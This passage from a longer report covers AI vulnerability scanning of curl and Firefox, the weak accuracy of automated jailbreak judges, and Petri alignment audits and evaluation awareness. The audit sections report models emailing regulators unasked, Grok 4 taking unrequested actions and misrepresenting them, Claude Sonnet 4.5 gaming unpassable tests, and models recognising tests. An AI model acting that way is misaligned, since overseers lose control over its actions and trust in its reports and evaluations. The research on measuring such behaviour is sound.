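Stenberg thinks a main reason the new tools found so many bugs is that they could read code that older analysers had never covered. A conventional analyser usually needs a working build of the program. Programmers can build curl for so many combinations of computers and libraries that no project could analyse them all. ZeroPath read all the source code without building anything.

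The tool also compared the code with its intended behavior. It found a function that would crash if callers left out a value, even though a comment marked that value as optional. It also found that curl's code for the old Telnet protocol broke the protocol's rules. It found both mistakes without anyone having to write a checker for them. However, an outdated comment can lead the tool to report correct code as wrong.

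Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that by April 2026 the share of reports to curl that were confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to its 2024 level or slightly above, even though curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. More of the other reports described ordinary bugs. Ending the bounty may have discouraged the worst reporters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other projects saw the same trend. In a poll Stenberg called unscientific, people from 27 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported it.

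### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a competition that measured how many flaws a tool misses, which reports from the public do not show. Seven teams reached the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, each with a system that combined language models with conventional tools. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. They had to prove each flaw with an input that made the program fail, and they earned more for repairing it.

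The finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, competitors found 37%.

Some of the planted flaws were easy to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the parts of the programs that contained the flaws. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in programs written in C. The organisers had made some flaws easy so that they could test the repairs. The competing systems also found 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the language models. In 15 of these 22 cases, the system had the considerable hint that the flaw lay in a recent change to the code. The 86% is therefore a poor estimate of how many flaws such a system would find in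 a large program with no hints.

Reliability mattered as much as skill. The second-place system showed no activity after the third of the seven phases, and the third-place system showed none after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a system using only basic techniques would have placed in the top three if it had kept running.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues counted 25. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* describes how outside engineers eventually reproduced 27 before reporting anything to the projects. Some of these did not count as security flaws. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so they do not consider an input that causes an error to be a vulnerability.

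### Results on widely used software

Big Sleep had found its first real flaw by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reported that by August 2025 it had found twenty in widely used open-source programs. In January 2026 OpenSSL, the library that had contained Heartbleed, announced twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Aisle as saying that its AI system found all twelve. Aisle also takes credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received CVE numbers for 2025.

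The largest published result comes from Mozilla's Firefox browser. Early in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 bugs in it, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla then used Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had not released to the public because of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single version. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

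In 2025, Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla estimates that its own work with language models accounted for about 345 of these. Some of these bugs had been in the code for 15 or 20 years, and one had survived extensive fuzzing by Mozilla and outside researchers.

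curl gave a different picture. In June 2026 an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on its code and sent 22 issues. One was a confirmed vulnerability by the time of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers agreed with five. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even that. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed repair would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

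| Search | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers's first list for curl, 2025 | Over 200 | Not given | About 50 |
| Mythos on Firefox 150, April 2026 | Not given | 271 | 271 |
| Trail of Bits engineer on curl, June 2026 | 22 | 1 vulnerability | Not given |
| OSS Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 bugs | 30 |
| FuzzingBrain, a Cyber Challenge team, on 26 projects | 62 | 43 | 36 |
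| Team Atlanta, the Challenge's winner, on 16 projects | 25 | 17 | 9 |

(The last two rows count work after the competition. Some reports in them may still have been awaiting a decision.)

The OSS Scanner's precision was 91% if ordinary bugs count as true reports, and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The lower figure is also partly because curl had begun to apply a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

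The projects also rate bugs differently. Mozilla gives a high rating to any bug with certain symptoms of memory misuse, generally without checking whether an attacker could exploit it. This saves time, and Mozilla would rather overrate a few bugs than dismiss a dangerous one. curl's maintainers consider whether a bug could hurt anyone in practice. These different standards partly explain the difference between 180 high-severity bugs in Firefox and five low-severity vulnerabilities in curl.

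### Demonstrating the flaw first

Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on its code and found that they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Those models assessed the code only by reading it. In 2026 Mozilla credited its better results to more capable models and to a system that made them test the bugs they suspected.

The system gives the model one file and tells it the file contains a bug. The model reads the code, forms a theory about what might go wrong, and writes a test case that should trigger the problem. It then runs the test on a copy of Firefox with built-in detectors that flag memory misuse. If nothing happens, the model can revise the test or drop the theory. Mozilla's staff then remove duplicates and assess the rest. Big Sleep also reproduces each bug before a person checks it (Çelebi, 2025, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability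 detection*).

Requiring a tool to demonstrate each flaw it reports reduces false alarms, the part of the base-rate arithmetic that matters most. In the earlier example, a tool examined 10,000 items and raised 575 alarms, of which 80 were true. Suppose requiring demonstrations removed all but one of the 495 false alarms, but also half of the true ones. Of the 41 remaining alarms, 40 would be true. Precision would rise from 14% to 98%, while recall would fall from 80% to 40%.

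The Cyber Challenge allows a small comparison on real systems. The organisers gave the teams 13 warnings of the kind a static analyser produces, eight true and five false. Two teams that mostly let a language model judge the warnings got 9 and 10 of the 13 right. Three others mainly endorsed warnings that matched a failure their system had already produced. Two of these made no mistakes, but they assessed only seven warnings and one warning respectively. The third, Team Atlanta, assessed eight and wrongly matched failures to two of the false warnings. Thirteen warnings are too few to rank the methods, but they show that relying on failures can leave many warnings unassessed, since a warning may be true even if the system hasn't produced a matching failure.

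Some real flaws also fail the test. One planted flaw made the program crash only on the second run, so systems that ran their input once threw away a correct answer. Another needed a different detector from the usual one, and only one team caught it.

Demonstrations are much less reliable as proof that a flaw is gone. Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, an input that triggered each planted flaw and asked it for a repair. Its repairs for 53 flaws stopped the failure and passed the program's own tests, but two human reviewers rejected 20 of them. Some of the rejected repairs hid the symptom and left the cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Others changed what the program did in ways its tests did not cover. The model in this experiment dates from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Among the competing systems, the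 share of repairs that were correct ranged from 23% to 100%.

### Confirming and repairing

By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Somebody has to check each report and judge its severity. If the vulnerability is real, the team also writes a fix, identifies the affected versions, publishes an advisory and corresponds with the person who reported it. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on this, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

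Better reports did not reduce the work, because a true report requires every step, while a false one can be closed after the first. Models do usually supply a way to reproduce the problem, which used to take reporters a lot of effort. The OSS Scanner also proposed repairs, and a few were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the repair.

In July 2026, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest. They felt the relief within days and no emergency occurred, but they still had vulnerabilities to fix afterwards. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. By November, the project had confirmed 81 in 2026.

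curl now handles reports of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help to assess and repair them. Attackers also get slightly more time to use those flaws, which Stenberg considers unfortunate but unavoidable. The project can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because a reporter can appeal and another organisation will then enter the flaw in the CVE catalogue.

Larger organisations can handle more bug reports. Over 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort. After the Cyber Challenge, a nonprofit arranged for engineers to reproduce the findings so the maintainers didn't have to. curl has no company behind it, and Stenberg wants the companies that rely on it to pay for more developers.

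### Which of the old limits remain

Language models have considerably weakened the rule "No Check = No Bug". They found mistakes in curl and Firefox that nobody had written a checker for, in code that conventional tools had examined for years. They can also read code without a build, which the older tools could not do.

When a tool must demonstrate a flaw, somebody still has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. This is easy for memory errors, because standard detectors recognise them, but harder for a logic flaw like WackoPicko's reusable coupon. A model may well understand that a coupon should work only once, but that is a judgement about what the owner wants, and no crash will confirm it. Requiring a demonstration did most to reduce false alarms, but it therefore suits some kinds of flaw much better than others.

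A clean result is still weak evidence that code is secure. Stenberg (2026) reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* on 11 May that Mythos's first scan of curl had found one low-severity vulnerability. Many people took this as a sign that others had already checked the code thoroughly. Fifteen days later, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. Unless nearly all the others were in code written after the scan, which seems unlikely, Mythos had missed flaws that other people found within weeks. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the OSS Scanner found the first curl flaw since 2023 that the maintainers rated high. The same service later sent curl the 45 mostly trivial reports.

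Mozilla also learned from what Mythos failed to find. In earlier years, researchers had repeatedly used one technique to break through a barrier inside Firefox, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block it. The logs showed that the model had tried the technique many times and that the new design had stopped it. Such logs are more useful than a static analyser's report of no bugs because they show which attacks the model tried, though not which ones it overlooked.

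Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called the browser's defects "finite" and said that defenders could "finally find them all". Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet done so. Stenberg is less sure that the flaws will ever run out, because curl's developers keep adding new ones when they repair old ones and write new features.

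## Automated judges of harmful output

Mozilla's system could check a suspected memory error in Firefox by running a test to see whether the browser failed. AI testers have no such check for whether a model's answer is harmful, so they need a judge to read it. Most tests for harmful output use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. An automated judge then decides whether each jailbreak worked. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful.

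### Scanners for language models

Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval, the company Giskard's tool of the same name, and Garak, which is associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, all work like this. In late 2024 Brokman and colleagues ran the four tools on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with about 5,000 prompts. They then labelled 1,045 answers by hand to see how often the tools had judged them correctly.

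All four tools made substantial errors. Garak had the highest error rate, at 37% in detecting successful attacks. In one group of tests, it reported that 23% of attacks on the model Command R had succeeded, with a margin of error of 26%. The true error rates may have been higher, because the researchers left out answers they found ambiguous.

Some errors came from simple word matching. One evaluator treated any answer containing "unethical" as a refusal, including one in which the model offered to write unethical content. Evaluators based on language models were more reliable overall but made stranger mistakes. One identified harmful advice in an answer but passed it because the answer also contained a refusal. Another marked a plain refusal as a failure because it didn't tell the user how to report a problem, a requirement that a different model had generated.

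The tools also reported widely different success rates for their jailbreak prompts against Command R, from 8% to 73%. Because the tools used different prompts and different evaluators, these figures are weak evidence of which tool was right. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this problem.

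Brokman and colleagues proposed that regulators set a minimum accuracy for evaluators. A scanner that fell short for one kind of vulnerability would not qualify to test for it, even if it had suitable prompts. Since then, developers of at least two of the tools have begun to measure their own evaluators. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a system that grades detectors from "excellent" to "critical" on a combination of precision and recall, with an example file from January 2026 that covers 38 detectors. Some detectors have no grade, and some of the labels behind the grades come from language models instead of people. A blog post by PyRIT's developers (2026) explains how users can test their own judge against human-labelled answers.

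Garak also compares a model's results with those of a set of recent models. According to Garak's *Calibration*, a model can get a very good relative score while failing most of a test if the other models failed it too. The comparison makes a score easier to interpret, but corrects for the judge's mistakes only if the judge makes them equally often on every model. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examines the effect of replacing Garak's judge, and treats the judge as a source of measurement error that needs an independent check.

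### A coin flip

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the kind of answers that attacks actually produce. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and put them to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

- Direct prompting repeats the request without disguising it.
- GCG adds a string of characters found by an automated search.
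- GCG-REINFORCE does the same, but uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- PAIR has a second model keep rewriting the request.
- Best-of-N makes small random changes to the request and tries up to 10,000 times.

People rated the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The raters considered whether the model tried to comply, not whether the instructions it gave would work. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four automated judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

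On a set of 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless, the judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. Changing the score at which a judge flags an answer did not help much. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 means guessing. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict. Similarly, the eleven website scanners tested on WackoPicko all missed the same eight flaws.

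The paper attributes the poor results to three shifts between the answers used to validate judges and the answers judged in these tests. Attacks can produce garbled text. Models differ in how they write, so a judge that works on one model's answers may fail on another's. Some subjects, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others, such as explicit violence. These effects also interact. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to direct requests, but 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

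Sampling many answers makes false positives much more damaging. Testers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ harmless answers is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If a judge has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one harmless answer is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000, and nearly 100% after 10,000. A model that never gave a harmful answer could therefore appear to have failed on almost every request. GCG-REINFORCE has a related weakness, since its search may find answers that the judge scores as harmful but people don't. Across the attacks, the answers mostly did not become more harmful in people's judgment as the search went on.

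### How far to trust the result

To save money, the researchers had people label only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Most attacks fail, and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have told them little. But labelling only flagged answers also removed the easy cases. Suppose a test produces 9,000 obvious refusals and 1,000 doubtful answers. A judge that gets all the refusals right and guesses on the rest is 95% accurate overall and 50% accurate on the doubtful answers. The coin-flip result is closer to a measure of accuracy on doubtful answers than of overall accuracy. The study also can't show how much harm judges miss overall, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed, including any harmful ones.

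Some of the paper's numbers conflict. It gives the number of labelled answers as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches that people labelled add up to 6,642. It also lists 1,437 answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. The counts are probably right, because the paper reports that the number of answers fell with each step up the five-point scale, which would be impossible if 78% were in the top three steps.

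If so, people considered only about 22% of the flagged answers harmful. The mix of attacks and models affects this figure, so it is not a general estimate of StrongREJECT's precision. Still, a false alarm rate of 78% is far above the 30% at which Coverity's users tended to stop paying attention. Programmers noticed false alarms because they had to investigate each one. In a jailbreak test, false alarms are usually counted in an overall percentage, and readers who see only that percentage have no reason to suspect them.

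### Correcting the score

The researchers correct for false positives by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. If 60% of attacks are reported as successful but only half of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 30%. This can change which attack looks best. A second attack with a reported rate of 45% and a precision of 80% would have a corrected rate of 36%, higher than the first. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it.

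The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting an attack as successful. If the judge's precision is 50% and its errors are independent, one flagged answer means a 50% chance that the model produced something harmful, and three mean an 87.5% chance. The real gain is probably smaller, because a judge that misreads one answer to a request may well misread the next for the same reason.

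Multiplying by precision removes false alarms, but testers also have to divide by recall to add the harmful answers that the judge missed. If the judge in the first example catches 75% of the harmful answers, the true rate is 30% / 75%, or 40%. Precision also depends on the base rate, so it is hard to transfer from one test to another.

Correcting with recall and the false-positive rate instead avoids that second problem, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds a margin of error. In one of the paper's examples, a judge with a false-positive rate of 30% gives a positive verdict on 30% of answers. The corrected estimate is zero, since false positives alone could account for all of those verdicts. Even if the judge scored unlimited answers, narrowing the uncertainty to less than ten percentage points would take about 200 hand-labelled examples. But the method assumes that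 the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and the test. The coin-flip study found that they vary with the attack and the model, so testers need labels from the specific combination of attack and model they are testing.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to pass marks. Suppose a model may fail on at most 5% of requests, and the judge catches 80% of failures but also flags 5% of good answers. The judge will flag an average of 8.75% of answers from a model that fails on exactly 5%, so the tester should set the limit on flagged answers at 8.75%. With a 5% limit, even a model that never misbehaved would fail the test about half the time by chance.

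All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if they are not, the measured error rates describe how often the judge disagrees with the human labelers, not how often it is wrong.

### Judges that agree with people

Other studies have found much better judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92% of the first set and 95% of the second. The second set contained no refusals, which are easy to judge, so they can't explain the 95%. JADES's developers built the first set, which might have favoured it, but a competing judge's developers built the second.

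JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse, even when they used the same language model. One such judge, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but its precision was only 64.7%. High accuracy was easy to reach on that set, because a judge that called every answer harmless would have scored 78%.

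In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 90% of 596 answers, while three small chat models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful ones. Gao had not tuned the chat models' instructions, and the answers came from a set made to validate the classifier, so the comparison may exaggerate the classifier's advantage.

Two further studies checked the judges they used to test other models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, labelled 600 answers about weapons and cyberattacks. Their automated judge counted an answer as harmful only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the dangerous details. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked 270 answers.

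| Judge | Labelled answers | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Gao) | 596 | 16% | 3% |
| Three small chat models (Gao) | 596 | 1–13% | 35–94% |
| JADES (Mu, second set) | 330 | 4% | 8% |
| JailbreakBench (Mu, second set) | 330 | 12% | 25% |
| Three-part system (Timm and colleagues) | 600 | 2% | 24% |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future* | 270 | 13% | 13% |

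(Several of these rates follow from the precision, recall and accuracy in the papers, which do not all state them directly.)

The last row differs from the paper's figures of 3.7% and 9.6% because the paper divides both the 10 false positives and the 26 misses by all 270 answers. The row divides the false positives by the number of harmless answers and the misses by the number of harmful ones. Axelsson's 1999 paper on intrusion detection confused two rates in a similar way.

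Some judges are therefore reasonably accurate on some answers. This is consistent with the coin-flip study, which shows that a judge's accuracy on one set of answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on another, particularly when an attack has produced thousands of answers and a judge has picked out the worst. Researchers are still looking for methods that depend less on an answer's style. For example, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tries to reconstruct the original question from the answer.

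### Harm that a judge misses

A false positive makes a safe model look dangerous and may lead researchers to think an attack works when it doesn't. A false negative makes a dangerous model look safe and, as with software scanners, is harder to discover. If 1 in 100 of the unflagged answers is harmful, someone would have to read about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Timm and colleagues' system rarely raised a false alarm but missed 24% of the harmful answers, and about a third of those in biology. A jailbreak counts as universal on the leaderboard if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. If the system missed 24% of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that mark. The misses are probably less even than that, since a strong jailbreak should produce clearer answers. Still, the researchers accept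 that their tests may have found more jailbreaks than they counted. They argue that this does not affect the comparison between companies, because the error rates were similar across models. That similarity is harder to check for the most resistant models, because they gave few harmful answers.

### From harmful answers to misalignment

A judge of harmful answers is given the user's request and has to decide whether the answer fulfills it. The judge in an alignment audit, such as Petri's, may have to decide whether a model lied, which depends on what information the model had at the time. It may also have to follow a long conversation with many tool results. The coin-flip study covered only single exchanges in text, and its researchers name agents and longer conversations as gaps. *MultiBreak* (2026) tested conversations with several turns and again found judges that erred in opposite directions.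 Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged fewer but agreed less well with people on some models. However, that study also concerned harmful requests, not deception or sabotage.

The error rates in these studies therefore can't serve as estimates for alignment audits, but they are a good reason to measure each audit's judge on labelled transcripts of the kind it will score, including transcripts from the model under test. Even a judge as accurate as JADES would produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If one transcript in a thousand contained deception, a false-positive rate of 4% would produce about 40 false alarms for each real case.

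People who read the flagged transcripts can catch those false alarms, though this takes time. They can catch misses only if they also read some of the transcripts the judge labeled harmless.

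## Petri and AuditBench: automated audits for misalignment

A judge can score only what happens in the transcript, so an alignment audit also depends on whether the auditor puts the target model in believable situations where it could misbehave. Petri, which Anthropic has used on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, relies mostly on a language model to create these situations. Researchers have measured how often models can distinguish Petri's scenarios from real use, and how often automated audits find deliberately planted misbehaviour.

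### From a seed to a score

Petri's first trial, in October 2025, included scenarios in which a model could expose wrongdoing at the organisation it worked for, although nobody had asked it to. An audit of this kind, as Anthropic described it, runs roughly as follows:

1. The seed instruction might say that the target works as an autonomous agent at a fictional company and comes across evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task.
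2. The auditor invents the company and some tools for the target, such as an email account.
3. The auditor gives the target its task, for example to summarise some documents for the next day's meeting. When the target opens the documents, the auditor writes their contents, with the evidence deep inside.
4. The target may just write the summary, or it may try to email a regulator. If it does, the auditor makes up a reply from the email program, and the target has no direct way to check that the message went nowhere.
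5. The judge scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other kinds of behaviour.

Everything in the scenario is text, so researchers can change one detail and run the audit again. Anthropic found that models reported wrongdoing much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. Some models tried to report acts that the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspected that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

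The trial tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall, with slightly less misaligned behaviour than GPT-5, but it often speculated that it was being tested, which made the comparison harder to interpret. Anthropic called the results "very provisional" and considered the scenarios too few to explore many unusual cases.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger test. The company added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and ran each with two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from three companies scored every transcript. Using several auditors and judges makes the result depend less on any one model's quirks, though it doesn't correct mistakes they all make. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

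Petri 3.0, released with the move to Meridian Labs, separated the auditor and target into components that users can modify independently. Anthropic hoped that moving Petri outside any AI company would make its results more credible. The UK's AI Security Institute already relied heavily on the tool to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

### What a score can be compared with

Petri's average scores do not measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. They depend on how many of the seeds give the model an opportunity for the behaviour being scored, and Anthropic calls that number "largely arbitrary". Suppose a model lies in half of the scenarios that tempt it to lie. If 40 of 100 seeds tempt it to lie, the audit will find lies in 20% of transcripts. Adding 100 seeds about other subjects would halve that figure, even though the model had not changed.

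The choice of scenario can affect audit scores more than the choice of model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* compared three coding models in three scenarios and scored how far they went beyond what the user had authorised. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models' average scores differed by at most 0.43 within a scenario, while each model's average differed by 0.47 to 0.67 between its best and worst scenarios.

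Testers therefore compare models on the same seeds. Anthropic, for example, described Claude Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression" from an earlier Claude model on overall misaligned behaviour in its automated audit. Such a comparison helps a developer decide whether its latest training went wrong, but it doesn't show that either model is safe. It is also valid only if the seeds, auditor and judge stay the same. The manager who upgraded Coverity and saw the error count triple was comparing results from two versions of the tool. After upgrading Petri, testers likewise have to audit the older models again.

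Even a comparison on identical seeds can mislead if one model recognises the tests more often than the other.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models have learned to recognise tests without anyone setting out to teach them. The nearest precedent in security is malware that checks whether it is running on an analyst's machine and, if so, does nothing harmful, but programmers have to write that check on purpose. Most vulnerability scanning doesn't face this problem, since scanning code doesn't change it and ordinary websites don't hide their flaws when scanned.

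*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models questions about where each transcript came from. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the newest model did best.

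The exact scores depend on the transcripts. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini, so a different mixture of real conversations could have changed the ranking. Many of the tests were also short question-and-answer exercises, which look quite different from a Petri audit. And a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

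The most direct sign that a model suspects it is being tested is a remark such as "this may be a test" in its reasoning. Counting these remarks gives a minimum for how often this happens, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was significant and "not always verbalized". According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the tests seemed unreliable. Static analysers, by contrast, generally give no warning when they fail to follow code.

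### Making the scenarios more believable

Anthropic distinguishes two sources of suspicion: careless staging, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results or a user who behaves implausibly, and the task itself. Sudden access to unusual authority and secret documents is grounds for suspicion even if the staging is perfect, but the auditor may need those elements to create the temptation.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to remove the first kind of clue. It rewrote many seeds by hand and added a filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and has the auditor redo any that seem unrealistic. Together these changes reduced evaluation awareness on Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The rewritten seeds alone reduced it by 21.7%, and the filter alone by 37.2%. These are relative reductions, so the two changes together would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.11.

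The measurements covered only awareness that models expressed. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. Users may also get less benefit than the headline figure suggests, because the filter is off by default, according to Meridian Labs' documentation. Settings also made a large difference to some website scanners.

To make opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, Anthropic had moved them later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material. As a side effect, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had probably just missed the opportunity. A lower score in such a case is no evidence of restraint, just as a clean website scan is no evidence that a page the scanner never reached is secure.

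*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a "realism win rate" to measure realism without relying on what models say. A judge receives one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and decides which is the test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for real use. If the judge could not tell them apart, the win rate would be about 50%.

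The researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five coding scenarios. In each, they told the model to repair a program without altering the tests, and included a test that no honest repair could pass. Ordinary Petri audits won 4.6% of the comparisons. The win rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor used real system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model), tool descriptions and code instead of inventing them.

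Real materials helped less when the task looked suspicious. In one scenario, the target was given information that it was about to be shut down and a chance to prevent it, and the win rate was near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the seed in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and using both real materials and the detailed seed raised it to 19.3%. Some of this suspicion may be impossible to remove, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to classify real conversations as tests if they involved harmful requests.

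Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic coding audits as in the ordinary ones. So a model that recognises a test, or could recognise it, does not always behave differently. But even the improved audits lost two-thirds of the comparisons, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

### What more realistic audits found

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a separate copy of the target model helps correct the auditor. Before each turn, the auditor drafts several possible actions, the copy criticises them, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. This made audits more realistic for all four models the researchers tested, but the best Claude model in the group, Opus 4.8,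 still recognised 93% of the audits when it compared them with real transcripts.

| Study | Target | Ordinary audit wins | More realistic audit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
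| *Continuation audits* | Three coding models | 29% | 42% |

(The studies used different judges and different real transcripts, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

When the audits were made more realistic, so that models were less likely to suspect a test, the two Claude models and Gemini received somewhat higher scores for concerning behaviour, but GPT-5.5 received lower ones. The audits had become longer, subtler and more gradual for every model, and Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the difference to how the models responded. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, typically when it had found documented wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no human to turn to. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

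Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the other hand, often refused in the ordinary audits because the auditor stated the harmful purpose. In the realistic audits, the harm was part of routine work for a plausible boss, and the model sometimes went along with it even after identifying the problem in its reasoning. An artificial scenario can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is. However, these results don't isolate the effect of evaluation awareness, because the scenarios differed in more than realism.

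Realism also has drawbacks. The more the auditor revised its actions, the more it tended to stray from the seed. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing on longer ordinary audits, with up to 235 turns instead of 30, the worst conversation from each audit was more concerning than what the realistic method produced. Longer audits may be the better way to find misbehaviour in current models, which the researchers think rarely behave well just because they are being tested, but they would be the wrong choice for a model that did.

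The continuation audits come closest to real use because much of each transcript is real. The auditor takes a recorded coding session, cuts it at a suitable point and continues it for up to three exchanges. These audits won 42% of comparisons with other real sessions, and the sessions they came from won 43%. In 900 audits, no target model said outright that it was being tested, though in five the target seemed unsure. Judges are partly judging the recorded session, which probably raises the audits' win rate, but the advantage is genuine because the target sees the same recording. The method needs recordings of suitable work, and so far researchers have tried it only on coding.

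### The auditing game

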